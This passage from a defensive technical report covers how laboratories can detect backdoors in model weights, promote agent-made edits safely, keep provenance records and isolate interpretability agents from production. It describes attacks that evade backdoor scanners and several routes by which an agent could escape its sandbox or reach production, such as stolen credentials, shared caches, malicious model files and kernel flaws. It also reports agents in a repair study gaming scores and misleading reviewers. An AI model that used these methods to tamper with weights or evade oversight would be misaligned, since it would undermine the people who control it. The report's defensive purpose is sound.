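- Of the 99,900 clean checkpoints, it flags about 9,670.

Only 91 of roughly 9,760 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, if a share *p* of checkpoints has a backdoor, and the detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the clean ones, the share of alarms that are real is

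*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With Astra's rates, about 7% of the alarms would be real, though this estimate rests on a single false alarm.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Showing a rate this low would take about 3,300 clean checkpoints with no false alarms, and Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on 31.

The same detector is much more useful when there is a specific reason for suspicion. If other evidence puts the chance of a backdoor at 50%, an alarm raises it to about 90%. Nobody knows how often tampering happens, so the rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. If agents tamper less often, an even smaller share of the alarms would be correct.

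### Searching for the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. It looks for three signs of a backdoor:

- When the trigger appears, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable.
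- The model has often memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor, and it will repeat fragments of them if prompted in a certain way.
- Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too, so the search doesn't have to find the exact text.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs neither the original model nor any knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the best published scanner that runs the suspect model also uses the attention pattern, and that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

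Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Triggers with varied results, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss other types, including triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

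A memory probe may also fail if the attacker edits weights directly, because without poisoned training examples the model may have nothing to memorise. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried a similar probe on two backdoored versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The hidden phrase appeared in 31 of 39 samples from the version that learned its backdoor from training data, but neither the hidden output nor the trigger appeared in any sample from the directly edited version. With only one model of each kind, the test suggests this weakness but doesn't show that it is general.

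Tanveer's own scanner feeds rare tokens to a model and checks whether it responds with something like a request to run a program. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so people would have had to review every one of them by hand. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on these models, so it may do worse on new ones.

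### Comparing a model with its original

If the suspect model should be identical to the original, an inspector who has the original can detect tampering by comparing hashes. Subtracting the original's weights from the suspect model's also shows where they differ. After an edit to seven neurons, for example, the difference is zero everywhere except in those neurons' weights.

Comparing weights can reveal a change that comparing answers misses. One of Tanveer's backdoored models was a version of Phi-2 with about 0.0002% of its weights changed. It predicted the same next token as the original at every position tested in eight ordinary prompts. But the change in its most altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average.

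Comparing weights is much less informative when the model has had legitimate training, because training changes weights almost everywhere. Tanveer's weight comparison flagged both a harmless fine-tuned model and a poisoned one. Both had changes in 196 tensors, and their largest outliers were 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations. In such cases the inspector has to work out what the changes do.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of translating such changes into words. Their most successful method works as follows:

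1. Subtract the original's weights from the suspect's to get a difference Δ*W* for each matrix that writes to the residual stream.
2. Split Δ*W* into a sum of rank-one pieces, σ*uv*ᵀ. In each piece, *v* is an input pattern, *u* is the direction the layer adds to the stream when the pattern occurs, and σ is the strength. Keep the four strongest pieces.
3. Use the original model to estimate how its later layers would transform *u*.
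4. Rank the vocabulary by how strongly the transformed direction promotes each word.

The method was tested on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version mentions whales in its answers whenever the trigger is present, and for it the method ranked a whale-related word first out of 72,558. The method placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings with different backdoors.

The researchers tested this against two methods that run both models on ordinary text. One compares the models' activations, as Minder and colleagues did with their narrowly trained models, and the other compares next-word probabilities. The researchers also made versions of the backdoor designed to evade detection. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word.

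| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor that leaves little trace in ordinary text | Backdoor disguised in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 |

No method resisted both kinds of evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to compare the models' weights and run the models on text. An attacker could try to combine both kinds of evasion.

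#### When the comparison finds the training data

For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false positives.

In one case, the backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests. The weight comparison ranked refusal words such as "cannot" and "illegal" highly, but when the researchers trained with low-rank adapters, refusal words ranked just as highly in the control. The ranking therefore showed that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

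In the other case, a method for finding the trigger itself ranked it first or second for three of the five backdoors. The method also ranked the trigger highly in the controls, because their training data contained it too. An auditor therefore has to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The ranks measure how prominently a method displays a word that the researchers already knew to look for. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list without knowing that it mattered. The controls also leave out a harmless model trained to talk about whales, which would probably produce a similar list. The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, and the effects of a smaller share might be undetectable among the legitimate changes.

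#### When the training recipe changes

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. For each token *k*, the method uses the original to measure the typical input *x*[*k*] that the token gives to a layer. It then calculates how strongly the weight change acts on that input:

σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*Wx*[*k*]‖

where the double bars mean the length of the vector. The method averages this over the matrices that read the input. The raw score is a poor guide, because it mostly reflects the original model. Even two unrelated, harmless fine-tuned versions had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

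*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) is that token's mean across the clean models and *s*(*k*) is its standard deviation. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the token with the highest *z* was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

The method can also raise an alarm whenever the highest *z* exceeds a threshold. At first, this flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test. A laboratory using such a detector would need to test it on every training recipe its teams use, because an unfamiliar one can look like tampering.

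Khilar also tested attacks designed to evade the method. One defeated it on all 16 models. Another trained the model to keep the score low and defeated the method on both trigger designs tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, but reporting candidates from every layer would probably cause more false alarms, and Khilar did not measure how many.

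Both studies tested backdoors that the models had learned through training, not small direct edits like those of Zeng and colleagues. Such edits are easier to locate by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones, if nobody has also retrained the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier *h̃* and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can slightly change any application *x* into *x*′ so that *h̃* makes the opposite decision.

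The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier *h* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see.

**The inspector can only submit inputs.** Any classifier can be given an undetectable backdoor if secure digital signatures exist. Even an inspector who can also query the original model has no computationally feasible way to find a single input on which the two disagree. The proof relies on signatures being infeasible to forge without the key, which is also what protects a signed checkpoint. Nobody without the key can therefore feasibly produce an input that activates the backdoor.

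When the inspector has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks built on random features, including one kind with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as Continuous Learning With Errors, are hard to solve. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random choices.

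The second result doesn't cover today's language models. According to Khilar, later work has extended it to pretrained image models, and to a class of deep networks for which it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Some backdoors can be detected, and Zeng and colleagues' detector found most of the ones in their tests. But a model that passes every efficient test could still have a backdoor.

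#### Backdoors learned from data

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the limit doesn't apply to one common kind of attack. In data poisoning, the model learns from labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training procedure to learn that rule. If the original backdoor errs on at most a share ε of triggered inputs and a share ε of ordinary ones, so does the defender's reconstruction. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

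The main practical difficulty is getting the examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, because a defender usually has none until someone has noticed the misbehaviour. The proof also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as an interpretability agent with write access could.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to neutralise backdoors instead of detecting them. One idea is to train the received model a little further, but they show that the signature-based backdoors can survive this. Another is to add random noise to each input, so that the small change that triggers the backdoor no longer does so. This works only if the size of that change is limited, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. Stronger noise may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser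 and others returned to the subject in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models: Backdoor Removal without Detection*, presented in 2025 at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference.

### What an untouched original makes possible

The bank in the theorem has no trusted version of its classifier, so it can only examine the one it received. A laboratory that kept its original can compare the hashes of the two models. A mismatch would show that the model had been changed, even if no feasible set of queries could reveal the backdoor.

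Reloading the original also removes a backdoor without the need to find it. Repairing only the suspicious parts is less reliable. When Khilar restored every weight the scan had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan had found a trace of the trigger, but most of the mechanism behind the backdoor was elsewhere or duplicated.

Later inspection needs an untouched original too, because both weight-comparison methods use it to calculate the difference and to interpret it.

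Reloading the original model discards useful edits along with harmful ones. If a laboratory wants to keep an agent's improvement, someone still has to decide whether the agent's changes to the model are safe.

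## How can a useful edit reach production?

Disposable instances keep every change out of production, but laboratories build some agents to repair models, and a repair is useless if it disappears with its instance. A laboratory therefore needs a promotion process to accept or reject edits for production. In the safest version, the agent submits instructions for making the edit and a separate service applies them to a clean base, so the agent's edited file never enters production.

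### Agents that are meant to change models

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's research agenda at Oxford, proposes agents that make lasting repairs to models. In one example, a doctor learns that a medical model used a patient's hair colour in its advice on surgery, and asks the agent to remove that influence. The agent finds the responsible parts of the model, tries several edits on held-out cases, measures their side effects and asks the doctor to approve the best one. It then changes the weights permanently and tests the result. It also checks for substitutes, because a model that no longer relies on age, for example, might start to rely on date of birth.

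This is still only a plan. It conflicts with the rule that no experiment may write to the base, because the doctor's correction is supposed to help every later patient. Barez accepts that permanent changes can compound and that two corrections might together create a new problem. A laboratory that has promoted ten edits already has 45 pairs that could interact.

One of the proposed repair methods also has a weak check. The method trains the model's weights until a second model, the investigator, outputs "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. The agent then checks the edit by putting the same question to the investigator on test cases. An edit optimised to produce that output may do so without fixing the behaviour, so the tests on actual medical recommendations matter more.

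The agenda contains a way around the conflict. Each correction produces question-and-answer pairs that document the fault. Twenty experts could each work on a separate instance, and the laboratory could later train a new model on their combined pairs without moving the edited weights out of the instances.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and tested agents that repair models by training them. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known faults, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score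 from a separate evaluator.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closes:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

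The agents outperformed the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent could only write training data, and its winning set had about 2,400 examples. The released model's training also covers many things outside the ten faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that repairs safety faults by fine-tuning.

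### What the agents handed over

In the study by Chen and colleagues, a method is a self-contained program that trains the model and returns the new weights. Before the program runs, one monitor checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data. Another compares the code with a short paper explaining the method, which the agent must write before it sees any results and can't change afterwards. The evaluator scores only the exact code that was approved. The agents work under a different account from the evaluator, so they can't read the hidden tests.

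A laboratory could use most of this design to promote edits to production. The main change is that a separate service, rather than each agent, should run the approved program and deliver the trained model. Otherwise, an agent could submit weights that the program did not produce.

Code review will not catch all cheating. A later search of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten attempts imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some attempts did more than one of these. Among the 39, only a lucky repeat reached the top three for its fault. The count includes only detected cases, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide, so a more deceptive agent could escape detection more often.

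The test for lost abilities was also fairly coarse. It rejected a method only if a model's 95% confidence interval on a general benchmark fell entirely below the original model's. With about 200 instruction-following prompts, a method could lower the score by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before being rejected. All ten reported methods passed, even though instruction-following scores fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

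Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a 3-point drop with the same rule would take about 3,200 prompts, 16 times as many. Comparing both models' answers prompt by prompt would take fewer. A laboratory should also measure each new version against a fixed early version. If it compared each version only with the last, ten edits could each lower the score by 3 points and still pass the test.

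### The file, the delta or the recipe

An agent can hand over its edit in three forms.

| What leaves the instance | What reviewers have to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The edited checkpoint | All 70 billion weights in a file the agent could write to | An undeclared change could be anywhere |
| The delta | The numbers in the delta | Nobody can tell from the numbers alone why they have those values |
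| The recipe | Readable code, data and settings | Rebuilding takes computing time, and training may give a slightly different model |

The recipe is the best choice for most edits. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, recommends the same approach for programs under the heading "Trust code, not individuals". Code stays the same while reviewers analyse it, whereas both people and agents make mistakes, lose their passwords and sometimes act maliciously.

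A delta is much better than a whole checkpoint, but a small delta can still do serious harm. Zeng and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in a handful of neurons. With a recipe, reviewers can ask where each number comes from. If the recipe defines a steering direction as the average difference between two sets of texts, the service can compute that average itself.

The laboratory can then promote an edit in six steps:

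1. The agent submits its recipe, and the controller destroys the instance.
2. Reviewers read the code, the data and any prompts that the code uses.
3. A promotion service that agents can't control runs the recipe on a clean base.
4. The service checks that the new checkpoint differs from the base only where the recipe allows.
5. The laboratory tests the rebuilt model and scans it for backdoors.
6. Authorised people approve the hash of that exact checkpoint, and the release service signs it as a new version.

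The laboratory keeps the old model so that it can go back to the old base if a problem appears later. SLSA lists two-person review of every production change as one way a large company can use its specification. For an agent's edit, both reviewers should be people, since two agents running the same model may miss the same problem.

### Checking the declared delta

Suppose that the recipe adds a correction to one matrix of the 140 GB example model, which has about 720 tensors. The other 719 must be identical to the base, and comparing their hashes is enough to establish this. For the edited matrix, the new weights *W*′ minus the old weights *W* should equal the declared delta:

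*W*′ − *W* = Δ*W*

Because of rounding, subtracting the base weights can give a slightly different change from the one in the recipe. In bfloat16, a common format that uses two bytes per weight, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. If the base weight is 1 and the recipe adds 0.005, the computer rounds the result to 1.0078125, so subtracting the base gives 0.0078125. If the recipe adds 0.003, the result rounds back to 1 and the change disappears.

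The service should therefore repeat the addition and the rounding, and require an exact match:

*W*′ = round(*W* + Δ*W*)

The recipe has to specify the calculation's precision and rounding rule. For a low-rank adapter, it also has to specify the scaling factor the software applies before adding the adapter to the model's weights.

The service must also compare the new file's list of tensors, their shapes and their number formats with the base's. Checking only the tensors in the base's list would miss an extra tensor in the new file. The tokenizer, configuration and message template should also match the base's, unless the recipe declares a change to them.

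Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing models with a declared base. The exact check is of little use to a laboratory if the recipe allows changes everywhere, but it becomes useful again if training is done through adapters. For example, the best method for deception in the study by Chen and colleagues trained only the attention matrices, so the service could require all the others to stay the same.

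Passing the check means that the agent has not slipped in an undeclared change. The declared change may still be harmful.

### Why training is hard to repeat exactly

Computers round after almost every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers above 2,048 are two apart:

- (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, because each 1 is lost in rounding.
- 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

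GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on timing, the number of GPUs or the software version. They usually add at higher precision than this, so the differences are smaller. But each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls random choices, not the order of additions. PyTorch can use repeatable algorithms for many operations, sometimes at lower speed, but doesn't guarantee the same result across hardware or versions.

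A closed-form edit uses a formula and has no long series of steps in which differences can grow. ROME's edit is an example:

*W*′ = *W* + *u*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with *u* = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *k* is the layer's input for the subject of the edit, *v* is the output the edited layer should give for it, and *C* summarises the layer's typical inputs. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *v*, apart from rounding. The service can get the same bits each time from the same *W*, *k*, *v* and *C* by doing the calculation in a fixed order on an ordinary processor.

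The vectors *k* and *v* are less repeatable, because *k* is an average of activations from a GPU and ROME finds *v* through a short optimisation. The service can compute them once, save them with their hashes and apply the formula to the saved values. An independent checker can then repeat the final edit exactly, and recompute the vectors to see whether they are close enough to the saved ones.

For a trained edit, the laboratory ships the rebuilt model and discards the agent's, so the two do not have to match. The laboratory has to rerun every test on the rebuilt model, because the agent's scores came from a slightly different one. Rebuilding with several new seeds also shows whether the original improvement was luck. Exploiting luck was the most common form of cheating in the Anthropic study.

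### What the provenance record contains

Provenance is the record of where a model came from and what was done to it. Someone investigating a fault a year later should be able to find the base, repeat the edit and see who approved it. A record for an invented edit might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
output      delta-0412.safetensors     sha256 9c1f...e2
model       prod-2026-10-candidate     sha256 b770...4d
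base        prod-2026-09               sha256 51ab...07
operation   add rank-one matrix to layers.41.mlp.down_proj.weight
arithmetic  32-bit, rounded to nearest bfloat16
code        edit.py, commit 7e20c4d    sha256 c0d9...5a
data        pairs-v3.jsonl             sha256 e83d...91
seeds       data 17, sampling 4
software    container image            sha256 04be...3c
agent       Claude Opus 5.5, run 8812
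attempts    6, all logged
purpose     remove password backdoor   (agent's claim)
written by  promotion service
approved    R. Lindqvist, T. Osei      (signed separately)
```

The number of attempts matters because the best result from 150 runs is weaker evidence than the same result from a single run. The purpose has a warning label because it comes only from the agent. The host system fills in the other entries from what it observed, and each reviewer signs the approval from their own account.

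An agent should not write this record itself, because it could name the wrong base or leave out a dataset or failed attempts. An older version of SLSA makes the same division for software. The builder, the service that runs the job, has to be trustworthy, but the person or program that requests it need not be. The record therefore lists the requester's settings as untrusted inputs.

Giving the agent's process a signing key would remove this protection. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, warns that a job able to run arbitrary code can also sign arbitrary outputs. The slides test a design by asking whether an attacker who fully controls the job can still produce a record that others trust. An interpretability agent with a notebook can run arbitrary code by design, so the signing must happen outside its instance.

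Even an honest host can miss an input. In-toto is an open framework for signed statements about software, and the documentation of its Go library, *package v1*, describes the list of dependencies as "best effort". A build script might download a second script, which then downloads something else. The list is more reliable if the instance has no network connection, because the instance can then use only what the controller attached.

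### Which format to use

Several existing formats cover parts of this record. An in-toto statement links the hashes of one or more files to a description of how they were made. SLSA provides a standard description for builds, with separate fields for the requester's settings, the builder's settings, the inputs and the builder's identity. In the example above, the recipe's settings would go in the field for the requester's settings, and the base, code and data would be inputs.

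No single log contains everything a provenance statement needs, as VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains for software. The storage system stores the hashes, and the job runner records who started each job and where the code came from. A laboratory would also have to get the approvals from its review system.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history to a file, showing what it was made from and how it was edited. It was developed mainly for photos, videos and other media, but developers can also apply it to models and datasets. An AI bill of materials mainly lists what went into a model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, both have fields for models and training data. Git-Theta extends Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, to model parameters.

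| Format | Most useful for | What a laboratory has to add |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Signed statements tied to exact hashes | A description of the edit |
| SLSA provenance | Inputs, settings and the service that did the work | Model-specific details such as tensors, seeds and rounding |
| C2PA | A history that travels with the model | Rules for rejecting a model whose history is missing |
| AI bill of materials | An inventory of models, datasets and licences | Evidence that the inventory is accurate |
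| Git-Theta | Storing, comparing and merging versions of individual tensors | Exact hashes, signatures and approvals |

Git-Theta can store an update as a low-rank or sparse change, which suits small edits. It compares tensors with an approximate hash so that rounding noise doesn't create a new version. This is sensible for storage but unsafe for detecting tampering, because the hash can miss tiny changes that matter.

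An in-toto statement with SLSA provenance is probably the best starting point for a laboratory, because it already separates the service from the requester. The approvals can go in a second statement about the same hash. None of these formats makes a bad edit safe, and SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and producers who deliberately create malicious software.

### Tracing a model without a record

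If a laboratory finds an edited checkpoint with no record, it can still test whether the checkpoint comes from a known base model.

The easiest way to test whether two models share an origin is to compare hashes of their tensors. After a small edit, most tensors still match the base model's exactly. Two independently trained models would practically never contain an identical large matrix, so even one such match is strong evidence of a common origin.

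Full fine-tuning may leave no exact matches. In that case, the laboratory can use the order of the neurons. Training starts from random weights, so neuron 17 in one model has no special relationship to neuron 17 in a model trained separately. In a fine-tuned copy, the two usually remain similar. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate the average similarity *s* between neurons with the same number in both models.
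2. Shuffle the neurons of one model and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Count the shuffles *b* that give a similarity of at least *s*.

If the models are unrelated, the real order is no better than a random one. The probability of a result at least this extreme is then

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + 999)

If no shuffle matches the real order, *p* is 0.001, which is good evidence that the models are related.

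Someone can hide a model's relationship to its base by reordering its neurons and their connections, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. A more careful test pairs up the most similar neurons before comparing the two models. An investigator who can see only a model's answers can check whether it agrees with the suspected base more often than unrelated models do, but this is weaker evidence.

None of these tests can replace a record. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will look related even if neither came from the other, and similarity doesn't show who made the changes or why. If an edit in such a file seems useful, the laboratory should write a recipe for the edit and rebuild it from that recipe.

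### Reports, code and steering vectors

Agents also hand over results that don't look like model edits but can still affect production.

If the serving software adds a steering vector to the activations on every request, the vector changes the model's behavior for every user, so it should go through the same promotion process as a change to the weights. Its file format should store only numbers, because some older PyTorch formats can run code when a program opens the file.

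Agent-written code needs the same review and testing as other code. Even an honest agent's report can mislead the people who decide whether to promote an edit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated safety research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Reviewers should therefore base their decision on tests they have rerun, and use the report as an explanation of what to test. A report can also contain instructions that another agent might follow, so a laboratory should pass it on as material to analyse, without the authority of a user's request.

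### Traits hidden in training data

Generated training data is harder to check than any of these, because it can pass on a trait that isn't visible in the text. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, extended experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They used the following procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, that it loves a particular animal.
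2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a "student" on the numbers, without the teacher's instructions. The student starts as the same model as the teacher.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts with 100 answers to each.

The table shows the share of the students' answers that mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The students were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the starting rate was 8.9%. The ranks refer to the students' adapters.

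| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |

Subliminal learning can be very strong, but it depends on the conditions. It was weak or absent when the adapter's rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It mostly disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of training with adapters.

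That conclusion may not hold for every model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish. They also reported that misaligned behaviour could pass through numbers in the same way. They didn't observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A laboratory's own agents could easily meet the conditions. A disposable instance has the same base as the production model, adapters are a common way to train models, and a product often uses one standard system prompt. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 74% of the methods used text that the target model had generated. Nobody has shown that an agent's data carried a hidden trait into a production model, but reading the data would not rule out such a transfer.

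The promotion service can regenerate the data with the clean base instead of taking it from an edited instance. It must also review the prompts used to generate the data, because in the wolf experiment the teacher's weights were unmodified and the trait came entirely from its prompt. The service could instead generate the data with an unrelated model, but the student could learn any visible faults that model has. With either method, the laboratory should test the trained student with the system prompt that users will get, since a test with a different prompt could miss the trait.

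### Keeping deliberately backdoored models labelled

Some research models have to contain dangerous behaviour. Barez proposes testing repair agents on models with planted backdoors, because the researchers then know what the agent should find and remove. A laboratory that loses track of such a model could later mistake it for a clean one.

A warning in the file name is not enough, because anyone can rename the file. A laboratory can put the warning in the signed provenance record, store the model separately and sign it with a research key. Production servers would reject that key, so they would not load the model even if nobody read the warning.

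The warning label also has to pass to anything made from the model. Editing a copy changes its hash, so a list of forbidden hashes won't match it. The controller can automatically add the warning to every record that lists the backdoored model as an input, including records for deltas, merged models and generated data. A repaired version should keep the warning even if its backdoor seems to be gone. If the laboratory wants to use the repair method in production, it can apply the method to a clean base model.

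Blind tests also require hiding the model's label, because an agent that can read it already knows there is a backdoor. The controller can give the agent a copy under a neutral number and keep the model's true identity, trigger and expected behaviour in a register that the agent can't open. Clean models in the same test should get neutral numbers too. When the test ends, the controller destroys all the copies and keeps only the labelled original.

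## How can the isolation fail?

Disposable copies protect the production checkpoint only if the agent cannot write to any location from which production loads weights. Copy-on-write redirects the writes an agent makes inside its instance, but it does not stop writes that reach the checkpoint another way, such as an upload with a stolen password.

The agents' path to the production model can have several steps. Suppose they can write to a cache of software packages. A build server installs packages from that cache every night, and its account can publish the software that loads the production model. The agents have no direct access to production, but a package they alter could be running there by morning.

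A laboratory can look for such paths by working backwards:

1. List everything a production server reads when it starts, including the checkpoint, the record of which version is current, local caches, configuration files and the serving software.
2. For each item, list the accounts and programs that can write to it.
3. For each of those, list who can control it by logging in, holding its credentials or giving it files to process.
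4. Repeat the third step until the list stops growing.
5. If an agent is on the list, remove the access that put it there.

### Paths to production and their safeguards

The most direct way for an agent to get around the isolation is to use a credential, such as a key or token, that can write to the production store. The agent could then upload a changed checkpoint as an employee would, without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. The controller should therefore fetch the base model before the agent starts and pass no credentials into the instance. Production weights should be in a storage account that no research credential can access, not even a research administrator's key.

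An agent with internet access may also find credentials that nobody gave it. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, in December 2023 Lasso Security discovered tokens that gave access to more than 600 accounts on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The accounts belonged to organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Isolation can also fail through shared storage, such as a cache of downloaded files or a volume, which is a disk that several sandboxes can attach. If experiments and production servers use the same cache, an agent can replace a file there without touching the original checkpoint. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that developers fetch models from Hugging Face by author and model name. Those names point to whatever the repository holds at the time. Production should have its own cache, and experiments should attach theirs read-only.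 Servers should also check each file's hash so that a replaced file fails to load.

Some model files, like some steering-vector files, can run code when opened, and model repositories can also contain separate code. An agent might export an edited checkpoint that a researcher later opens on a machine with production access. Any code in the file would then run with the researcher's permissions, even though the controller had already destroyed the instance.

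A service that opens files for many users is a bigger risk. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers built a malicious model file that let them impersonate the Hugging Face account that automatically converts models to a safer format. An attacker could have used this to replace the models of users who trusted the account. A laboratory can accept only formats that store numbers, refuse custom code at loading, and do any conversion in another disposable sandbox that holds no credentials.

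Sandboxes also depend on outside services, such as package servers, job schedulers and log stores. These services often have permissions that the agent lacks, and an agent that can misuse a service can use its permissions. Cutting a sandbox off from the internet achieves little if the agent can make an online package server fetch things for it. The safest arrangement is to install all packages beforehand and connect the instance to nothing. If an experiment needs a service, the laboratory can provide a private copy of that service with no other connections.

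The sandbox can have flaws. A container, a common kind of sandbox, shares its host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let an agent take over the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which leaves less shared software to attack. Interpretability experiments usually need a GPU, whose driver can also have flaws. Laboratories should use virtual machines for this work, install security updates quickly, and keep nothing on the host that gives access to production.

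### Two things to check in Seer

Seer, the library for interpretability agents, illustrates two of these checks. It stores models on a shared volume, and some of its experiments pass access tokens into the sandbox.

Seer's quick-start guide lists downloading the model before starting the sandbox. If the download is a separate step, the sandbox only needs to read the volume that holds the model. The guide doesn't specify whether the sandbox can also write to it. If it can, an agent that saves an edited model over the cached one will change what the next session loads. A researcher can check by trying to create a small file in the model folder from inside a sandbox, which should fail if the volume is read-only.

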